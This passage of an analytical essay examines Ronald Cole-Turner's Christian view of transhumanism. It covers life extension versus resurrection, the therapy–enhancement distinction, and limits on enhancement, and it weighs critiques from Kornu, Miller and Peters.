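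Life extension adds years to the life a person already has. The body is in better repair but is still the same kind of body, and an accident could still end its life. According to Labrecque, Cole-Turner expects the promises of longevity researchers to come true within the next century. He also does not think the Bible is hostile to long life, since in Genesis Methuselah lives nearly a thousand years, and he regards death as an intrusion into God's original plan.

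But he says resurrection is best seen "not as resuscitation but as transformation, glorification, and exaltation". The same person lives on, while the material basis of that life changes in ways nobody can describe. The story of Lazarus, whom Jesus called out of his tomb, helps show the difference. As Labrecque points out, Lazarus came back to a mortal life and would have to die again. Christians believe that Jesus rose to a life that death could no longer end.

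More years could even make things worse. Cole-Turner wrote in 2009 that Christianity offers life "not by making us immortal but by making us new", and he objected to eternal life without death "as if prolonging selfishness were a good thing". He thought that, at worst, technology might provide a "self-isolating eternity" that amounted to hell. Peters makes the same objection in terms of sin, arguing that technological immortality would make people's estrangement from God everlasting. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender is gentler in Christianity Today's *Is Longer Better?* (2013). He sympathizes with the desire for more life but hopes for a different kind of life, which God gives and human ingenuity cannot produce.

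This argument assumes that there will be a resurrection. Cole-Turner's blog post set aside whether technology will succeed, but a transhumanist can fairly question his assumption too. If it is wrong, a person who accepts fifty extra healthy years is not settling for less. So the argument gives Christians a reason not to exchange their hope for the transhumanist one, but it gives unbelievers very little reason to prefer the Christian hope.

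People can also want both a longer life and a life to come. The philosopher Francis Bacon considered the prolongation of life the noblest goal of medicine, and Daly quotes his defence of it against the charge of impiety. Bacon compared the body to the shoes and clothes of a traveller crossing the wilderness to the promised land, and counted it a gift of grace if they did not wear out on the way. Descartes too hoped science might delay old age, but in 1646 he wrote that instead of a way to preserve life he had found something easier and surer, which was not to fear death. His belief in a life to come seems to have lessened his interest in a longer one. Cole-Turner fears that interest in a longer life may now weaken belief in a life to come.

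Kurzweil hopes for a universe made intelligent throughout, so his hope is not too small in scale. In the 2017 chapter, Cole-Turner presents it as the secular counterpart to the Christian hope for a transformed cosmos. The difference must therefore lie in what the new universe is for, and Cole-Turner's claim that the Christian version is more profound rests on its serving God's purposes. He also cites a biblical text, which Mercer and Trothen reproduce, saying that what people will be "has not yet been revealed", except that they will be like Christ. This gives Christians far less detail than Kurzweil provides, but it does tell them what sort of character to expect.

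### Three divergences in *Zygon*

Menacho and Puig-Puig also find three differences, which only partly overlap with Cole-Turner's. In their view, transhumanists, unlike Christians, look for salvation within this world rather than beyond death, think mainly of the individual rather than a community, and trust technoscience rather than God.

Cole-Turner fully agrees with the point about trust, since it is his own contrast between technology and grace. He accepts the point about this world and the next with a qualification. He too places resurrection beyond death, but he expects God to transform the present creation and thinks human work may contribute.

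Cole-Turner is least close to Menacho and Puig-Puig on individualism. Kenosis does turn people towards others, and in *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress* Kornu reports that the 2018 essay calls for a collective life modelled on the cross. But Cole-Turner keeps individual immortality among the themes of Christian transhumanism, and Kurzweil's vision of a cosmic intelligence is hardly individualist. Menacho and Puig-Puig acknowledge that the Transhumanist Declaration calls for solidarity with all people, though they think the movement's social vision is underdeveloped. They also discuss kenosis, but mainly to describe what kind of God Christians believe in, whereas Cole-Turner makes it a test of how Christians should live.

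They are also more doubtful about technology than he is. They approvingly quote his view that the central question is whether technology, when it advances evolution, contributes to God's purposes. But they deny that technology can cause theosis, are sceptical that it could make people more loving, and leave open how far it might be an ally of grace.

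## How much enhancement does Cole-Turner think Christians can endorse?

Cole-Turner sets no specific limit on how much enhancement Christians can endorse. He cares more about why people want it, whom it serves and whom they thank for it. In 2005 Daly complained that it was "not entirely clear" where Cole-Turner would draw the line. His later essays explain his reasons better but don't make the line much clearer.

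### God's doing and human work

In his 2015 *Theology and Science* article, Cole-Turner says that God works through technology and that people may contribute to what God is doing, "but it is always God's doing". He had used a version of this idea to defend genetic engineering long before he wrote about transhumanism. Daly explains that he took it from Genesis 2, where God plants a garden and puts people there to till it. Cole-Turner reasoned that if God can garden through people, God can also alter genes through geneticists.

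He added that God engages in genetic engineering only when it fits God's purposes. Without that condition, Christians would have to count nerve gas as God's work. But the condition also means nobody can tell which technologies to accept just from knowing that God works through some of them.

Cole-Turner was bolder at the end of *Technology and Eschatology*. He writes that it is wrong "to drive a wedge between divine and human action", as if God did only those things that have no cause within creation. He thinks technology creates new things rather than merely tinkering with a fixed world. If it makes people godlike in any sense, "it is God equally with technology itself that is the cause", and the process affects God too. He takes the idea that God is affected from process theologians, who follow the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, and from some recent theologians of the Trinity. He doesn't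 even object when transhumanists expect the singularity to become a power greater than technology, since for monotheists "creative power can only be one".

In both positions, God's action and human action are not rivals, so a Christian can credit God with an achievement without denying the human part in it. The positions differ on whether God and technology share the work "equally". In 2008, they are more like two people sharing a job. In 2015, technology is closer to a pianist's piano, which is needed for the music but does not share the work of playing, and the answer no longer depends on creation changing God.

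Cole-Turner puts this better in a 2022 chapter that Peters summarises. He says that Christians never limit their hope to what creation can produce on its own, whether by evolution or by technology, but that God's transforming presence always reaches creation through created things. This lets Christians value what technology achieves while hoping for more than it can provide.

### Therapy and enhancement

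Cole-Turner's early work on genetics came close to the view, held by many people, that technology should heal but go no further. Daly counts him among those who wanted to preserve the distinction between therapy and enhancement. He defined a genetic defect as anything that causes a condition like those Jesus healed out of compassion. His examples include skin diseases, neurological disorders and the loss of sight, hearing or the use of limbs. Even then, he hoped technology would help unfold "new dimensions of existence", which sounds like more than healing.

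By 2017 Cole-Turner had stopped relying on the distinction between therapy and enhancement. In their podcast interview, he and Redding discuss why people cannot use it to answer moral questions. His parallel between enhancement and glorification suggests one reason. If going beyond what was there before were wrong in itself, the glorification Christians expect from God would be wrong too.

That argument has a gap, since God may do things that people may not. Most Christians believe that God may decide when a person dies but do not conclude that doctors may too. The parallel therefore shows only that there is nothing wrong with surpassing the normal human state. To justify human enhancement, Cole-Turner also needs his claim that God works through technology.

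The idea of a normal state is also a problem. In the passage printed with the podcast notes, Cole-Turner says therapy aims at a state people regard as normal, "even if it never actually existed". He doesn't believe in a historical Eden, so he can't measure health against Adam and Eve, and an evolving species has no original condition for doctors to restore. Medicine already crosses the line between therapy and enhancement. A vaccinated child can resist diseases that healthy children used to catch, and few Christians think the vaccine needs special justification.

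### A goal nobody can define

In *Techne and Teleios*, Cole-Turner denies that theologians can describe the perfect human. He starts from the biblical word *teleios*, which means "mature" or "perfect", and concludes that theology rejects "the possibility of any defined human goal". On his view, then, theologians can't use such a description to set the limit in place of the distinction, judging an enhancement good if it brings people closer to the description and bad if it takes them past it.

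Cole-Turner's answer draws on Gregory of Nyssa, whose reasoning Kornu sets out in *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress*. Gregory thought God's infinity was the source of God's beauty and goodness, whereas Greek thinkers had tended to distrust infinity because something without boundaries seemed chaotic. For Gregory, human perfection consists in becoming more like God. A finite being can always become more like an infinite one, so each stage is a new beginning and no description of a perfect human could be final. God also increases people's desire as they advance, so they never lose interest. Gregory called this endless progress *epektasis*, after Paul's phrase about "straining forward to what lies ahead".

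Cole-Turner had observed in 2008 that transhumanists name no final state either. Those who think the universe has no purpose must each choose a direction for themselves. Gregory's Christians, however, are heading towards God, so they can tell whether they are moving in the right direction even though they can always go further.

It seems to follow that enhancement doesn't bring people closer to perfection just by making them cleverer or longer-lived, and isn't wrong just because it makes them too clever. It also seems to follow that a person with a severe intellectual disability is no further from the human goal than a genius is. Cole-Turner's conclusion supports these inferences, and the last one partly answers Hart's complaint about sacrificing present people to future ones.

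This argument removes one objection to enhancement but doesn't make a case for it. Gregory was describing endless growth in virtue and closeness to God, which is not a reason to want endless growth in memory or lifespan.

### The limits that remain

Four limits are left: motive, service, justice and credit to God.

The limit on enhancement that Cole-Turner states most often concerns motive. In an early passage that Daly quotes, he describes people as "anxious, competitive, offended by age and decline", and says these needs pervert the moral meaning of their technology. He says people begin by relieving human pain and end up trying to relieve "the pain of being human". Cole-Turner also mentions service himself, but he gives "a longing to serve" as an example of a good motive, not as a separate requirement.

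Cole-Turner mentions justice in only one sentence of *Technology and Eschatology*, where he says the religious passion for it "should never be downplayed" as believers help bring about a technological future. He doesn't explain there what justice requires, so it is an inference that he would object to an enhancement only the rich could buy. He directly states the demand that Christians credit God in the 2015 article.

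Treating the four as conditions that any enhancement must meet is also an inference. If they are conditions, none limits how large a change may be.

### A treatment that slows ageing

Cole-Turner comes closest to applying these limits in "Extreme Longevity Research", his chapter in Maher and Mercer's *Religion and the implications of radical life extension* (2009). *Trying to Live Forever?*, a survey in *Dignitas* of Christian responses to much longer lives, quotes the key passage. Cole-Turner finds "risk but no essential conflict" between the technology and Christian faith. The risk is that more years will only prolong selfishness, but he doesn't think everyone who wants a longer life is selfish. For a person who wants to serve others or grow spiritually, the technology "might be an aid rather than a risk to faith". Daly reports that Cole-Turner similarly suggested at a 2002 conference that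 longer lives might lead to collective spiritual growth.

The following illustration is not Cole-Turner's. Suppose a pill slows ageing and keeps people healthy until about 130. Ruth, a retired teacher of 70, wants it so she can bring up her orphaned grandchildren. Her neighbour wants it because he can't bear the thought of the world going on without him.

The distinction between therapy and enhancement gives no clear answer here. Ageing is normal, so slowing it counts as enhancement, but the pill would also delay heart disease and dementia, which doctors already try to prevent. Cole-Turner's limits are more useful. He would presumably encourage Ruth and worry about her neighbour, although they want the same pill. He would expect both to thank God for the extra years. If the pill cost as much as a house, justice would be a problem for both of them, but a subsidy could solve it. Dignitas classes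 all his objections to life extension as cautionary rather than prohibitive, meaning that people could in principle overcome them.

Other Christians set different limits. Nigel Cameron and Amy DeBaets, in the same 2009 book, accept such technologies for healing, but say that anyone who uses them to turn humans into something else usurps the resurrection. Meilaender thinks a human life has a shape, which includes growing old and making way for the next generation. That objection would apply to Ruth however good her reasons were. Waters rejects transhumanism, but he might find it hard to refuse her, because he says the proper goal of medicine is to enable love of God and neighbour, with longer life as a side benefit.

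Judging by motives is difficult because people often misjudge their own. Cole-Turner should be especially aware of this, given his interest in Augustine's account of self-deception. Ruth may be more afraid of dying than she admits. She will also still have decades left after her grandchildren grow up.

Cole-Turner's main test, which concerns a person's motive for enhancement, works best for an adult believer deciding about her own body. This leaves out many of the hardest cases. A regulator could not ask everyone why they wanted a pill that lengthens life. If parents could give their descendants the same benefit by altering an embryo's genes, the person who lived longer would have had no motive to examine.

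### Kornu on progress and effort

Kornu rejects Christian transhumanism along with the secular kind. In *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress* he gives two reasons, one about progress and one about how humans act.

He says that before the seventeenth century people studied nature partly to improve themselves, by training their minds and mastering their passions. Francis Bacon then redirected this study towards mastering nature to relieve human misery. Kornu thinks transhumanists combine Bacon's project with Friedrich Nietzsche's idea that a drive for power underlies all life. They want endless growth in power, whereas Gregory wanted endless growth in love. Kornu acknowledges that some transhumanists deny Nietzsche's influence, but says this is not important for his argument. It is more important than he allows, since a scientist may study ageing because she has watched her father decline, and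 Kornu would have to show that she is really after power.

He also concludes from Cole-Turner's use of Gregory that "technological progress and divine progress are one". That goes well beyond the 2022 essay. Cole-Turner sees the human goal as a relationship with God, which can't be measured by technical progress.

Kornu makes a more interesting argument about agency, that transhumanists rely on effort alone, while deification requires what he calls active receptivity. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Simone Weil, in which a student struggles with a geometry problem for an hour and seems to get nowhere. The student has to make the effort but can't force the insight. Kornu finds the model for this in Jesus's prayer in Gethsemane before his arrest, as the theologian Maximus the Confessor interpreted it. Jesus's human will accepts God's will, even though it means suffering. For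 Maximus, the deified person reaches an "ever-moving rest", in which love keeps growing but the striving is over. Kornu says transhumanists never rest because they never reach their goal.

This argument works well against someone who expects everything from technology, but less well against Cole-Turner, who makes self-emptying the core of theosis and says that whatever people achieve is God's doing. A Christian researcher who works hard on ageing and would receive any success as a gift looks a lot like Weil's student. Kornu could answer that the student will accept whatever solution she finds, while the researcher has already decided what the solution should be. That may be true of some researchers, but it is a reason for them to hold their aims more loosely rather than a reason to stop.

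Kornu also thinks suffering can help people grow in love. His sister Lillian, who died after treatment for leukaemia, thanked God during that treatment for her cancer because it had made her give up her idols. He does not consider suffering good in itself, and he says Christians should try to relieve it. Lillian herself had chemotherapy, radiation and a bone marrow transplant. Her story shows that a person can grow through suffering that medicine fails to remove, but Christians can't use it to decide which suffering to leave alone.

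### Human rights and an unfinished humanity

Joseph Miller, who heads a centre for Christian apologetics, worries about what happens to human rights if nobody can say what a human is. In *Can Christian Ethics Save Transhumanism?*, he argues that people have human rights only because they are human. If Christian transhumanists treat humanity as open-ended, he says, an appeal to human rights expresses only the current consensus, and researchers might sacrifice people now for a better species later. In *Christian Transhumanism and the Loss of Human Personhood*, Miller (2024) adds that such Christians' worldview gives them no basis for ruling out racial or technological hierarchies.

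He quotes Cole-Turner's claim that "a humanity that cannot be changed cannot be redeemed". But he is wrong to say that Cole-Turner replaces redemption from sin with salvation through technology. In the same passage, Cole-Turner says that sin and "the grace of redemption" change human nature.

The charge about rights also confuses who is human now with what humans may become. A baby will change enormously, but people give her rights without waiting to see what she becomes. Cole-Turner can deny, as he does in 2022, that anyone can define the human goal and still say that every patient in a hospital today is human.

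He also has a possible basis for human dignity. In their podcast notes, Redding and Cole-Turner place everything that people are, have been or will become within God's plan, and they list the rejection of racist interpretations alongside the doctrine that God became human. If people have dignity because God took on their humanity, it doesn't depend on their abilities, and enhanced and unenhanced people have it equally. This reply is partly an inference from brief notes. It would not persuade an unbeliever, but Miller's own appeal to the image of God wouldn't either.

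Miller has a stronger point when he quotes Cole-Turner as saying that neither the individual nor the species "has lasting cosmic significance". Cole-Turner adds that in the human lineage the cosmos has become conscious of itself. On this view, humans matter because of something that happened through them, which fits badly with his hope that God will raise individual people from the dead. He does recognise the danger of racism, and Miller quotes his observation that scientists can no longer answer racists with a simple story of everyone coming out of Africa, because ancient human populations interbred. But since Cole-Turner sees that danger, he should say more plainly why each person matters.

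### Peters on sin and hubris

Peters is more of an ally than a critic, and he presents Cole-Turner as strengthening the connection between Christianity and transhumanism. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, Peters warns that transhumanists overestimate what technology can do, which he calls "Promethean hubris". One writer he quotes expects "an entirely new species of gods" after the singularity. Peters wants Christians to thank God for human creativity, to treat technology only as a means, and to rely on grace because people will go on sinning whatever they invent. He prefers the name "Transhumanist Christianity" because it makes Christianity the noun and gives it priority.

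Cole-Turner accepts much of this. His insistence on crediting God serves the same purpose as gratitude does for Peters. He also wrote, in a passage Daly quotes, that the trouble with seeing humans as God's cocreators is "not our smallness or weakness but our selfishness". Daly still thought Cole-Turner tended to minimise the chance that people would use genetic technology against God's will.

The end of the 2008 paper is most open to Peters's warning. Someone who considers technology "only a tool" could hardly call it a cause equally with God, or be so relaxed about a singularity that outgrows the technology behind it. Cole-Turner does add that it would be "too simple" to say the singularity is God. The 2015 wording is much less open to that warning.

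Peters and Cole-Turner also differ about how far enhancement should go. Peters largely endorses the moderate transhumanism of the philosopher Benedikt Göcke, who would let people strengthen capacities that are part of human nature but not replace humans with posthumans. Cole-Turner, in a line Miller quotes from the *Dialog* article, calls going beyond current human nature "the definitive Christian commitment". He means a transformation that God has promised, but since he also believes that God works through technology, it is hard to see why he would stop where Göcke does.
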